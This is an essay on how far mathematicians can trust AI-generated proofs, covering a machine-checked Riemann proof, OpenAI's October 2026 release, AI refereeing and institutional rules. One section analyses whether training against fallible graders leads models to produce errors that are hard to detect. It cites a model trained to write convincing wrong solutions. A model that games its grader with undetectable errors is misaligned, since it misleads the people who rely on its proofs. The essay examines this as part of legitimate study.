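Mathematicians can already explain part of the Riemann proof. Bartosz Naskręcki, who posts as nasqret, describes it in his atlas as one hard estimate followed by two well-understood steps. The estimate concerns sums over prime powers. Let Λ(*n*) be log *p* if *n* is a power of the prime *p*, and 0 otherwise. The simplest such sum is

*G*(*y*) = Σ Λ(*n*)(*y*/*n* − 1) − *y* log *y* + (1 + γ)*y*,

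where *n* runs up to *y* and γ ≈ 0.577. The last two terms remove the expected size of the sum, so *G*(*y*) measures how irregular the primes are. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, *G*(*y*) stays within roughly 0.05√*y* of a constant. A zero of the zeta function with real part β greater than 1/2 would instead make it swing up and down by amounts that grow like *y* to the power β.

The hard estimate shows that, for every small ε, certain combinations of these sums stay below *x* to the power 1/2 + 9ε throughout a window from *Y* to *Y* to the power 3/2, and that such windows occur for arbitrarily large *Y*. Roughly speaking, the windows are long enough to contain many swings, so a zero with real part greater than 1/2 would make the combinations exceed this bound. Therefore no such zero exists. Apart from those at the negative even numbers, the zeta function's zeros come in pairs, ρ and 1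 − ρ, so a zero with real part below 1/2 would have a partner with real part above 1/2. All of these zeros must therefore have real part exactly 1/2.

Nobody has fully explained why the ceiling holds. The proof uses much of modern number theory, along with chains of about √*x* theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested the number √*x*.

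Since the certification, people have tried several approaches to this problem. Sernau's rewrite has a compact edition of 112,827 lines, about 76,000 of them code. The edition meant for reading has about 300,000 lines, so the shortest version is evidently not the easiest to follow.

Rubinstein posted a 164-page guide on the day of the certification and expanded it to 265 pages a day later, adding the simplest case of the construction, worked out in full. McBurnett lists two further accounts from November: a 45-page outline of the shortened proof, also by Rubinstein, and a 73-page account by Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University that identifies the steps taken on trust. In December Holtz simplified the analytic part by showing that it is enough to examine a sum at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81 and so on.

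Neither Rubinstein's long guide nor Holtz's paper proves the arithmetic estimate. AI systems drafted Rubinstein's guide and Adriazola's account, so Tao's warning about prose that covers the new idea too quickly applies to both.

Three days after the certification, the mathematicians Sahay, Sawin and Silberman proposed a Polymath project, a large, open online collaboration. According to Fukui, one of its goals is a human-readable proof of the Riemann hypothesis and its generalisation.

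### What understanding adds to a machine check

The circle example shows how an explanation can be worth more than the theorem it explains. A line can't cross a circle three times because substituting the line's equation into the circle's gives a quadratic equation, which has at most two solutions. Anyone who knows this can see that the same is true of an ellipse, and that a line crosses a curve of degree three at most three times, unless it is part of the curve. Someone who knows only that a kernel accepted the theorem about circles learns none of this.

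Fukui's conclusion that methods "only travel through minds" is probably too strong. McBurnett reports that within ten days of the Riemann announcement, and before anyone had a complete explanation, the company Axiom had extended Alpöge's method to whole families of number fields, assuming three published theorems. Formal code contains the method as well as the result, and people working with AI can evidently adapt the method to a closely related problem. It is much less clear whether they can apply it to a distant one without understanding it. Gamburd cites a more demanding test for AI proofs from Timothy Gowers, which is that their methods should be new and surprising but seem natural in hindsight.

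Tao worries that an unexplained solution can even do harm. In early September, Tao (2026) argued that the Navier–Stokes problem matters mainly for the mathematics that attempts to solve it would produce, because engineers and weather forecasters already know well how far they can rely on fluid simulations. A solution generated mostly by AI might end work on the problem without producing that mathematics. Something similar happened to foliations after Thurston. The Riemann hypothesis seems safe from this, judging by how quickly people started work on explanations, but it was the most famous open problem in mathematics. Few of the hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October are likely to get the same attention.

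Understanding also helps people notice that something is wrong before they can say exactly what. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI*, call this the "smell" of a proof. A proof smells right when it makes clear which steps are substantial and which are routine. Like Granville, they think local errors in such a proof are more likely to be repairable. A machine-checked proof has no local errors, so this benefit is smaller there, but understanding remains important for statements and definitions. Buzzard and Ellenberg noticed the missing clause in the first formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, an omission no kernel would have detected, because they knew that the zeta function has no value at 1.

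But formalisation can also expose misstatements. McBurnett reports that about ninety people and their AI agents worked through Masullo's 940-page draft in Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. They also showed that the whole argument rests on one step equivalent to the generalised Riemann hypothesis, so the draft assumes what it sets out to prove. A person or an AI agent had to suspect this equivalence before Lean could confirm it.

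The clearest loss is in teaching. Thurston estimated that one specialist can often explain a major new proof to another in minutes, to a room of specialists in an hour, and to readers in 15 or 20 pages. Interest in the Riemann proof is high, and a talk about it by the number theorist Jack Thorne packed a Cambridge lecture theatre, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. But until someone explains the arithmetic estimate, anyone who lectures on the proof will have to ask the audience to accept the central step because Lean verified it.

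## How far to trust AI proofs that have no machine check

Many AI proofs, unlike the Riemann proof, have no machine check. More than half of the 722 mathematics papers OpenAI released on 6 October 2026 came without Lean code. Mathematicians developed their habits for judging written proofs with human authors in mind. They read parts of a proof closely, but they also consider who wrote it, what the author would lose by being wrong, how well it reads and how the author answers questions.

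### The October release

Published figures for the size of OpenAI's release differ because they measure different things. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) gives 722 papers on 372 problems, so some problems have more than one paper. A count of 719 leaves out the three papers that OpenAI withdrew. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the release covers about 9% of them. OpenAI claimed complete solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%.

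Sources disagree more about how many papers had Lean code. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) gives OpenAI's own figure of 300 formally proved main results for 719 papers, or about 42%. Xena finds some Lean code for around 45% of the papers, but some of it proves only part of a paper. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share with formal proofs at about a third. Leaving out the roughly 38 results whose code misses the main theorem would reduce Xena's count from 290 to 252, or 35% of 722, close to Quanta's figure. Even by OpenAI's count, about 420 papers had no formal proof of their main result.

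OpenAI withdrew the three papers the day after the release because of a single sign error, which invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. None of the three had Lean code. Leech and colleagues report that another 14 papers had needed repairs by 10 October.

Seventeen of the 722 papers, or 2.4%, have known faults. Bergman found serious errors in a third of the papers in his sample, but he had read every one of them. If the papers people read are typical, the share with known faults should be about the true share of faulty papers, multiplied by the share of papers that someone has read carefully and by the probability that a careful reader finds the fault in a faulty paper. If people had carefully read half of the papers and caught 80% of the faults in them, 2.4% would mean that about 6% of the papers are faulty. If they had read a fifth and caught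 half, it would mean about 24%.

The known faults therefore give only a lower bound on the total. A paper with no reported error may have convinced several experts, or nobody may have opened it. On 7 October, Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs so far. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Henry Wilton wrote that he cared about at least thirteen of the problems and expected that going through their proofs would take months. In mid-November, many of the papers with Lean code still awaited Buzzard's tests.

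Some of the papers also depend on one another. One gives a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. This 62-page paper relies on two others from the same release, both of which Leech and colleagues described as unconfirmed. If each of the three is correct with probability 0.95, independently of the others, the full proof is correct with probability about 0.86.

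### Record and reputation

A mathematician's track record is a sample of their earlier work, usually in the same field. A model's track record can be much larger, and anyone with access to the model can extend it by giving it problems whose answers they already know. From track records alone, we could therefore know more about a model's reliability than about most authors'.

But the record applies to one model, used in one way. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* dates the start of the model's training to 28 August, so in October its record was a few weeks old. OpenAI also says that its most striking result in number theory, which rules out zeros of the zeta function with real part above 7/8, did not come from its standard procedure. That result has a Lean proof, but without one, the model's other papers would be a poor guide to whether it was correct.

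A useful record also includes the failures. Wilton complained that OpenAI had not shared how it chose the problems or how often its attempts failed. The company did publish the number of problems it tried. That number shows how often the model produced a paper, but readers need to know how often those papers are right.

A model also has no career to damage if its proof is wrong, as a human author does, so the incentive to be right has to come from whoever publishes its work. When OpenAI released ten earlier results in August, its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* stated that a model generated the arguments but that "we take responsibility for their correctness".

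The quick withdrawals in October suggest that the company meant it. Still, a company that publishes 722 papers at once has little to lose if any one of them is wrong. Wilton objected that the October papers name no authors, so no individual mathematician vouches for them. Companies also benefit from impressive announcements. Yale professor Daniel Spielman observed that almost all the papers about people using language models are written by the companies that make the models. "It comes across as a bit of an advertisement," he says in Scientific American's *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI*.

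### Style and answers to questions

Fluent writing is some evidence that a human author is competent, because people who don't know a field can rarely write about it convincingly. But AI models can write confidently about any field, whether or not they have a proof.

Bad writing is not a reliable sign that a proof is wrong, either. The October release includes a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked on the conjecture for years. Her husband, Aaronson, published messages in which she called the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". The paper mentions earlier work without explaining how its own proof avoids known obstacles, and she found many of the citations irrelevant. A reader who judged the paper by its style would have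 rejected it, but it has a Lean proof.

Something similar happened in August, when Alpöge announced that the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, a consistent way to label its points with triples of complex numbers. The question had been open since 1947. The paper, written with Claude, is nearly 100 pages long. According to Kakaes in *Transformation*, the topologist Mohammed Abouzaid found it so poorly written that it would take a while to check. Phillip Engel of the University of Illinois in Chicago did "all the computations necessary to convince myself that it's true" and wrote a clearer account. Boris Alexeev of OpenAI formally proved a version of the statement. Experts now think an influential 1996 paper was wrong to claim that no such structure exists.

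Asking the author questions is more useful. Moshkovitz asked OpenAI's model Astra what one component of the construction guarantees, and it answered by combining claims from throughout the paper. A model will answer such questions at any time, for any number of readers.

A model's answers about a proof are different evidence from a human author's. Wiles's failure to satisfy Katz was informative because nobody knew the proof better than Wiles did. A model's explanation of a paper may be no more informed than another reader's, and it may include an argument that the paper doesn't contain. If that argument is correct, it repairs the proof, but the original text still has a gap. Either way, the answer is useful only if the reader can check it.

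### The unit distance conjecture

Specialists can make up for much of this by vouching for a proof under their own names. They did so for a result OpenAI announced in May 2026, which disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart on a line give *n* − 1 such pairs, and a suitable square grid gives somewhat more. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for every δ > 0, the number of pairs stays below *n* to the power 1 + δ once *n* is large enough.

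Disproving this requires arrangements that exceed the bound for some fixed δ and for arbitrarily large *n*. No single picture can show that, so the counterexample needed a proof just as a positive theorem would. It came from a general-purpose reasoning model that OpenAI was testing on a collection of Erdős's problems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*.

OpenAI gave several mathematicians early access to the proof, and specialists checked it and explained it in a companion paper. Tech Jack Solutions names Noga Alon of Princeton as one of the co-authors and says that another had criticised OpenAI's mathematical claims the previous autumn. A critic's approval is especially good evidence, because a critic would have been glad to find a mistake. As with Perelman's proof, readers of the companion paper could rely on named experts who had reconstructed the argument,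 instead of having to trust the model or the company.

This took the attention of several leading mathematicians for one result. OpenAI released results on 372 problems in October.

### Solutions that already existed

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to supposedly unsolved Erdős problems. The model had found these solutions in the published literature, and Weil deleted the post after a backlash over the claim that they were new.

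According to Scientific American, this began when a mathematician named Sawhney, who had been using ChatGPT to search the literature, entered one of Erdős's problems and got a reference. He and Mark Sellke, who had recently joined OpenAI, then used it to find lost solutions to nine other problems and partial solutions to eleven more. A website that tracks Erdős's problems had listed them as open, which meant only that its maintainers did not know of a solution.

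The proofs may well have been correct, since mathematicians had already published them, but the claim that a model had discovered them was false. A machine check would not have exposed this, because a kernel accepts a copied proof just as it accepts a new one. Scientific American reports a similar case from early 2026, in which one of Axiom's proofs turned out to be a misrepresented result of a literature search.

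When a company announces that its model has solved an open problem, readers have to ask separately whether the proof is right and whether it is new. Finding the same argument in an old paper shows that the proof isn't new, but makes it more likely to be correct. Searching the literature has also been valuable in itself, as AI tools have helped to get about 100 of Erdős's problems marked as solved, mostly by finding existing solutions.

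### What experts found when they graded AI proofs

Companies choose which proofs to publish, so their releases can't show how often a model's proofs are wrong. First Proof, a project run by university mathematicians, avoids this problem by setting research questions whose solutions have never appeared in public.

OpenAI tried the first ten problems in February 2026 with an internal model. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that for proofs like these, "correctness is hard to establish without expert review". According to PulseAugur's *OpenAI tests new model on challenging math proofs, achieving partial success*, experts thought at least five of the ten attempts were likely correct, while another that had first seemed correct turned out to be wrong.

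The second round was much more rigorous. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran four AI systems themselves on ten new problems, each with a human proof of at most eight pages. One system was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and academic teams had built the other three on top of public models. The organisers had first tried the problems on several weaker settings and models, which solved none. The four systems had 24 hours and no human help, and produced 39 solutions.

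About 30 experts graded the solutions at Harvard in June, without knowing which system had written which. Each solution got at least two reports and one of four ratings: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. For seven of the ten problems, at least one solution got one of the top two ratings. For two others, the best solution needed major revisions. No system made substantial progress on the remaining problem, which was in metric geometry.

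Seven out of ten is less reassuring than it sounds for someone who has to decide about a single proof. Three problems had no passing solution, and only one solution was missing from the whole test, so at least 11 of the 39 solutions (28%) failed, and the true figure may be much higher. But newer models are considerably stronger, and the organisers deliberately chose problems that standard approaches don't solve, so the failure rate is weak evidence about the October papers.

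The referees' comments may stay useful for longer than the scores. They often found that a solution explained routine steps in great detail but passed quickly over the hardest step, sometimes with an appeal to "standard arguments". Some solutions cited papers that do not contain the claimed results. Several solutions to one problem followed an earlier paper by the problem's author almost line by line, even reusing its labels, without citing it. But one system solved a problem about random differential equations by a new method that impressed the referees.

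### AI systems as referees

AI models could review the many papers that no expert has time to read. To interpret their verdicts, we would need to know how often they find the error in a faulty proof and how often they report an error in a correct one. We can't estimate these rates from individual successes and failures. AI models helped readers find problems in Masullo's 940-page draft within hours. But several AI reviews of an algebra paper missed two gaps that GPT-5.6 Sol later found by formalising the paper. In First Proof, the academic systems tried to check their citations, but many bad ones still got through.

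Measuring these rates requires correct and faulty proofs that experts have already graded. First Proof published its 39 solutions with the referees' reports, so they could serve as a small test for models that did not see them in training.

Most papers may be correct, so an AI referee could raise more false alarms than true ones. Suppose that 42 of the 420 October papers without a full formal proof are faulty, and that the referee flags 80% of faulty papers and 20% of correct ones. It will flag about 34 faulty papers and 76 correct ones, so more than two-thirds of its alarms will be false. It would still be useful, because experts could start with 110 papers instead of 420, and only about 8 of the 310 papers it passed would be faulty. If it also identified the exact step that triggered each alarm, experts could dismiss many false alarms quickly.

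A second AI referee helps only if it has different weaknesses from the first. If two referees each catch 80% of errors and their misses are independent, together they miss 20% of 20%, or 4%. If they always miss the same errors, together they still miss 20%.

Real referees probably fall somewhere in between, and adding more of them does not remove the errors that none can detect. The most worrying case is a model that referees its own proofs, since it will probably miss the same errors it missed while writing them. Experts who had used only one of the two referees could not tell these cases apart. They would have to give both referees the same faulty proofs and count how many errors both missed.

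### Are AI errors harder to see?

Some people who accept that human and AI authors both make mistakes still think that AI mistakes are more dangerous. The argument runs as follows:

1. Developers train models by rewarding answers that a grader approves.
2. The grader, whether a person or another model, misses some errors.
3. A wrong proof whose error the grader misses therefore earns the same reward as a correct proof.
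4. So training removes the errors that are easy to see and leaves, or even encourages, the ones that are hard to see.
5. Human authors do not go through any comparable process.

It follows that a reader is less likely to notice an error in an AI proof than in a human one.

This effect can be large. Suppose a grader checks 1,000 faulty proofs and has a 90% chance of catching the error in 900 of them, but only a 10% chance in the other 100. It will pass 90 proofs of each kind, so the share with hard errors rises from 10% to 50%. A second reader with the same abilities would catch 82% of the errors in the original 1,000 proofs, but only 50% of those in the 180 that passed. Publishing only the proofs that a grader approves is enough to produce this effect. Training can add to it by making the model more likely to repeat whatever passed.

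Whether the second premise holds depends on the grader. If the reward comes from a Lean kernel, a model has almost nothing to exploit, though it might still learn to choose a convenient formal statement. The fifth premise is doubtful, because human authors also correct the mistakes they can see and submit the rest, and journals publish papers in which referees find no errors. Voevodsky's false theorem of 1989, for example, survived for 24 years. Training seems to differ only in degree, in that it can repeat this selection far more often than a mathematician can in a career.

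The best evidence for the argument comes from a model that Kirchner and colleagues trained to write convincing wrong solutions. As training went on, people working under time pressure became worse at judging its solutions. This shows that training can produce errors that people overlook. But the developers rewarded that model for being wrong, whereas ordinary training also rewards correct proofs. If correct proofs are easier for a model to produce than wrong ones that escape detection, training will mostly make it more correct.

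The First Proof reports fit the argument poorly. The weak points were in the hardest steps, where experienced referees look first, so experts found them, though pages of careful routine detail might impress a less expert reader. The paper on the Unique Games Conjecture fits even worse, because its main theorem is correct and it does almost nothing to persuade anyone. The three October withdrawals were due to a sign error, which any mathematician might make.

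All of this evidence is biased, though, because it includes only errors that somebody noticed, and we can't tell from it how many others remain hidden. A better test would be to formalise AI proofs that experts had already approved and count the mistakes this reveals. There is already a rough human baseline. Quanta Magazine reports that Axiom found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers while formalising the classification of finite simple groups.

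Until someone runs such a test, the argument justifies treating a grader's approval as weak evidence if the grader resembles the one used in training, or if the developer has already used it to choose which proofs to publish. Approval from a reader or program with different weaknesses is stronger evidence, even if that reader or program catches fewer errors overall.

### More proofs than readers

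The October model had resolved more than 100 open problems by 21 September, less than four weeks after OpenAI began training it. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the October results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000.

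Reading is much slower. At Harvard, about 30 referees spent two days on 39 solutions of at most 12 pages each, which is about one and a half days of one referee's work per solution. At that rate, the 420 October papers without a full formal proof would take about 630 days of expert work even if they were equally short. Many are longer, and the paper on the zeros of the zeta function has 199 pages.

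The world's mathematicians could together spare 630 days to judge papers, but few of them can judge any given paper, and those few are needed for every paper in their field. Proofs and Prompts reports that Xiaolei Wu found almost all the major open problems in his field in the section on group theory. A specialist in such a field would once have had years to study each proof before the next breakthrough, and in that time other people might have exposed its errors by trying to use it.

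Later use of a theorem is also a weaker check on it when the users are AI systems. Four other papers in the release cite the result on the zeros of the zeta function. A human author who derives something absurd from a cited theorem will usually suspect the theorem, as did the editor whose student had relied on a false paper. A model might also trace the absurdity back to the theorem, but if it builds a consistent series of papers on a subtle error, the citations will look like confirmation.

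Experts should first read the papers that many others depend on and those whose conclusions contradict the literature. They could leave most of the routine checking to Lean, because formalisation is getting faster. Anthropic's researchers announced on 9 November that they could formalise Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours instead of 11 days.

As formalisation gets easier, a missing formal proof becomes stronger evidence of a flaw. In October it was weak evidence, because OpenAI seems to have released the papers before it had finished formalising them. If a paper on an important problem still has no formal proof a year later, readers will have to wonder whether someone tried to formalise it and found a gap, as Fukui did with his magic squares.

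## Rules that institutions apply to AI-generated mathematics

Mathematicians disagreed about how to treat incomplete proofs long before AI systems wrote any. In 1993 Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn proposed that authors label speculative results and keep them apart from proved ones. An author without a full proof would write "conjecture" instead of "theorem" and "predict" instead of "show". Much of the credit for the result would go to the people who proved it rigorously. Jaffe and Quinn feared that otherwise whoever first sketched an argument would claim all the credit, and nobody else would have a reason to finish the proof.

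Michael Atiyah, a Fields medallist, agreed that readers should be able to tell a rigorous proof from a heuristic argument. But he objected to the proposal's authoritarian tone, as Fukui notes, and thought new ideas need room to be unreliable at first. Thurston replied that the product of mathematics is understanding. Saunders Mac Lane, also responding, mentioned in passing that part of the classification of finite simple groups was still unpublished. His remark supports labelling, because in 1994 mathematicians were citing the classification as a theorem, and many outsiders could not have known that a case was missing.

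Jaffe and Quinn's proposal only partly fits unchecked AI proofs, because they had in mind authors who know that their arguments have gaps. An AI system usually presents its proof as complete, and nobody yet knows whether it is. Calling the result a conjecture would be misleading if the proof is correct, as most of the proofs in OpenAI's October papers may be. It is more useful to state who or what has checked the proof, and to update that statement when someone formalises the proof or finds an error. Atiyah's objection hardly applies to such a label, which takes one line to write and discourages nobody from exploring.

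Jaffe and Quinn's rule about credit has held up less well, because it assumes that rigour is the slow and difficult part. If an AI system can formalise a result in days, explaining the result may take far more work than proving it formally. Thirty-two mathematicians met at Harvard in October 2026, and in Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) they recommend crediting people who turn a verified AI proof of an important result into readable mathematics. They also want the profession to put less weight on being first, especially when AI tools can produce the argument with little work.

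### The Leiden Declaration

On 2 June 2026 a working group of sixteen researchers published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which grew out of a conference at Leiden University the previous September. The group asks mathematicians to:

- disclose the AI systems, proof assistants and other software they used
- take sole responsibility for the correctness of their papers, including the citations
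- give credit to people and not to automated systems
- search for the sources of ideas that an AI system supplied, and admit it in the paper if they can't identify them
- provide formal proofs where this is feasible

The group asks professional societies to set standards that address the particular risks of AI results. For example, a journal might require a formal proof or a human description of the central argument. The group wants results to keep appearing in peer-reviewed venues, which it says press releases and blog posts cannot replace. It also says authors should be able to refuse the use of their work as training data. It wants companies that work with mathematicians to meet the standards mathematicians expect of one another and to let their employees speak openly about company policy.

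The group also holds that, in principle, nobody should need proprietary knowledge or equipment to understand a proof. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis meets part of this standard, since anyone can download the files and check them without access to Claude.

The International Mathematical Union, the Royal Dutch Mathematical Society, the Mathlib Initiative and an institute for computer-aided reasoning at Carnegie Mellon University endorsed the declaration. It had about 130 signatories at publication and now has 4,445. These endorsements do not make the recommendations binding. Gizmodo's *A New Declaration Warns AI Could Threaten the Foundations of Mathematics* quotes Christoph Sorger, the union's secretary general, as saying that he did not expect every colleague to agree with every sentence.

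The newsletter essay *The Leiden Declaration* argues that the working group describes mathematicians' values well but that its recommendations mostly protect their culture. The insistence on peer-reviewed venues is perhaps the best example. If the value at stake is independent verification, a Lean file that anyone can run serves it better than one anonymous referee's report. But journals also judge whether a paper is readable and credits earlier work, which Lean does not check.

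### Who can be the author of an AI proof?

Some mathematicians did not sign the declaration because they think an AI system that generates a valid proof should sometimes count as its author. *Quick clarification on authorship*, a post on the blog Silicon Reckoner, defends the declaration against this objection and treats authorship as a political decision. OpenAI took a position close to the critics' when it published its ten results in August. It argued that claiming human authorship for a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent how it was produced, but the company took responsibility for correctness.

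The same post quotes the rules of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a leading publisher in computer science. An ACM author must be an identifiable human being who has made a substantial intellectual contribution and takes full responsibility for the work. A proof that an AI system found without help might therefore have no eligible author, because the system is not human and the people who ran it may not have made a substantial intellectual contribution.

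The difficulty is that a single list of names has to record both who found the proof and who is responsible for it. When all the authors were human, these were nearly always the same people. One reader of the post suggested naming the AI system as a co-author while the human authors take responsibility for everything. The Harvard group suggests listing each participant's role, as laboratory scientists do. Either approach would give readers the information they need, so the remaining dispute is mostly about the word "author", though someone still has to be accountable for errors.

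The American Mathematical Society's ethical guidelines, which Fukui cites, make the author mainly responsible for correctness. The society also has an Advisory Group on Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical Community, whose remit includes the use of AI in publications.

If coauthors do not divide up the roles clearly, the Harvard group wants each of them to understand the paper in detail and answer for its claims. It adds that neither formal checking nor AI checking "replaces this responsibility". That is right for much of a paper, including its citations, its account of what is new and the match between its formal and informal statements, but it seems too strong for the steps of the proof. Readers lose little if Alpöge can't personally vouch for a step that several independent kernels have accepted. In any case, he respected the spirit of the rule by not publishing a paper.

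### The dispute over OpenAI's release

In September 2026 nine mathematicians formed the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. OpenAI had approached some of them about an external advisory board, but they set up an independent group instead. The members are unpaid and, AGMAI states, have no power over any company's decisions. Hairer (2026) writes in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that they signed nothing limiting what they may say in public, apart from the usual confidentiality requirements.

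The group asked mathematicians how AI companies should release results and received more than 600 replies. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) begins by asking companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other people cannot use. The group then sets out what companies should do if they continue. If a mathematician fully understands a paper, that person should post it, submit it to a journal and give talks about it. If nobody understands it, the company should:

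- search the literature and cite related ideas, even if its model found them independently
- produce a version in the style of a normal mathematical paper
- deposit the work in a repository that no AI company controls
- publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost
- formalise the proof as far as possible, and state clearly how much of it is formal
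- explain how it chose the problems and how many comparable ones the model failed to solve

The companies should also pay for work on understanding the results, with existing nonprofit institutions deciding where the money goes.

OpenAI released its 722 papers a week later and said it had drawn on this advice. It published many Lean proofs, the number of problems attempted and an estimate of the average computing cost, and it promised to fund workshops and conferences. But Leech and colleagues found prompts and reasoning summaries for only ten of the proofs. OpenAI also put the papers in its own repository on GitHub, a site for sharing code, though it wrote that it was exploring community-hosted alternatives.

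The Association for Human Mathematics objected to the release itself. In a statement the next day, AHM (2026) called it "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. The association pointed out that nobody had asked for this work and that the company had ignored AGMAI's opening request. OpenAI's reason for continuing such tests is that they help it develop tools for scientists.

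The association is right that OpenAI did not do what AGMAI most wanted. But AGMAI had also asked companies that already have significant results to release them as soon as possible, so withholding the papers would also have gone against its advice. The association's stronger claim, that the release does not advance mathematics, is hard to maintain about a machine-checked proof of the Unique Games Conjecture unless only human understanding counts as progress. If the association holds that view, as it may well, even a complete set of Lean proofs would not have answered its complaint.

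### Limits on submissions

arXiv, the online repository where most mathematicians post their papers before publication, permits authors to use AI as a research tool. It received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier, across all the sciences it covers. On 1 October it introduced a stricter limit on how many papers each person may submit. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, describes the limit as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

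The limit is two submissions a month, including rejected papers, according to 闻乐 (2026), a writer for the Chinese outlet QbitAI. At that rate, one person would need about 30 years to submit OpenAI's 722 papers. The limit has not reduced total submissions so far, presumably because few authors had been submitting more than two papers a month. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) puts October's total at 42,000.

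Unlike most of the other rules, this one protects the moderators' time. The table gives each rule's main purpose and what a machine check would change.

| Rule | Main purpose | Would a machine check make it unnecessary? |
|---|---|---|
| State how far anyone has checked the proof | correctness | No, because readers need to know that the check took place |
| Have a referee check the proof | correctness | Largely, if an expert has compared the formal statement with the intended theorem |
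| Name people who answer for the paper | responsibility | Only for the steps of the proof |
| Disclose AI use, prompts and failed attempts | credit, and evidence of the model's reliability | Partly, because readers no longer need the model's record to trust this proof |
| Cite the sources of ideas | credit | No, because a kernel accepts a copied proof |
| Provide a human account of the argument | readability | No |
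| Limit monthly submissions | moderators' time | No, because moderators do not referee proofs |

### The million-dollar prizes

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each of its seven Millennium Problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem. The current rules, in Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), date from 2018 and set three conditions:

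1. The solution must appear in a qualifying outlet, normally a refereed mathematics journal of worldwide repute.
2. At least two years must pass after publication.
3. The solution must gain general acceptance among mathematicians worldwide. The institute may judge this from articles, conferences and awards.

If the institute then decides the solution deserves detailed consideration, it appoints a committee of at least three people, including two experts, to examine it.

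Fukui thinks these rules belong to a time when acceptance had to build up slowly because nobody could check correctness directly. He argues that this time "has ended" for problems that experts can state formally in advance. In his proposal, a public registry would hold the formal statements, anyone could submit a proof, and a kernel would determine whether it was valid. The prize committee would only have to agree on the statement beforehand.

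He is mostly right about correctness. A check by several kernels against Mathlib's own statement is better evidence than a referee's report, and two more years of scrutiny would add little. But some delay would be wise. An automatic prize for settling the Collatz conjecture could have gone to the false disproof of July 2026, days before anyone reported the kernel bug behind it. A million dollars would also give people a strong reason to look for such bugs, or for mistakes in the registered statement. And some statements, such as the Hodge conjecture, are hard to register.

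The rules also govern credit, which a kernel can't assign. The institute may share a prize with someone whose earlier work the solution crucially depends on. It would have to consider sharing the prize for the Riemann hypothesis, since Alpöge set out to adapt Stepanov's method. The rules provide for awards only to people, so Claude could not receive a share.

The Clay Mathematics Institute gave its current position on 4 December in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026). It called the announcement of the Riemann proof a moment of "enormous historic significance" and looked forward to the struggle for "a rigorous human understanding". It acknowledged that the rules dated from when formal verification was much less developed, but said their principles "remain valid". Those principles concern correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". It said it was also following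 the growing understanding of the Navier–Stokes results. The institute has not announced a prize for either problem.

Fukui's argument does not address the second of these principles. But the institute's wording assumes that mathematicians come to accept a proof by understanding it. If number theorists instead accept the Riemann hypothesis because a machine has checked the proof, the institute will have to decide whether "general acceptance" means relying on a theorem or understanding its proof. The rules leave that decision to the institute's discretion.

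The rules also let the institute relax its conditions on where a solution is published if experts advise that the solution is likely to be correct. The kernels' results would be excellent grounds for such advice. Under earlier rules, the institute offered Perelman the prize in 2010 although he had never submitted his proof to a journal. He declined it. For the Riemann hypothesis, someone still has to write a paper. If a qualifying journal published one in January 2027, the institute could not award the prize before January 2029.
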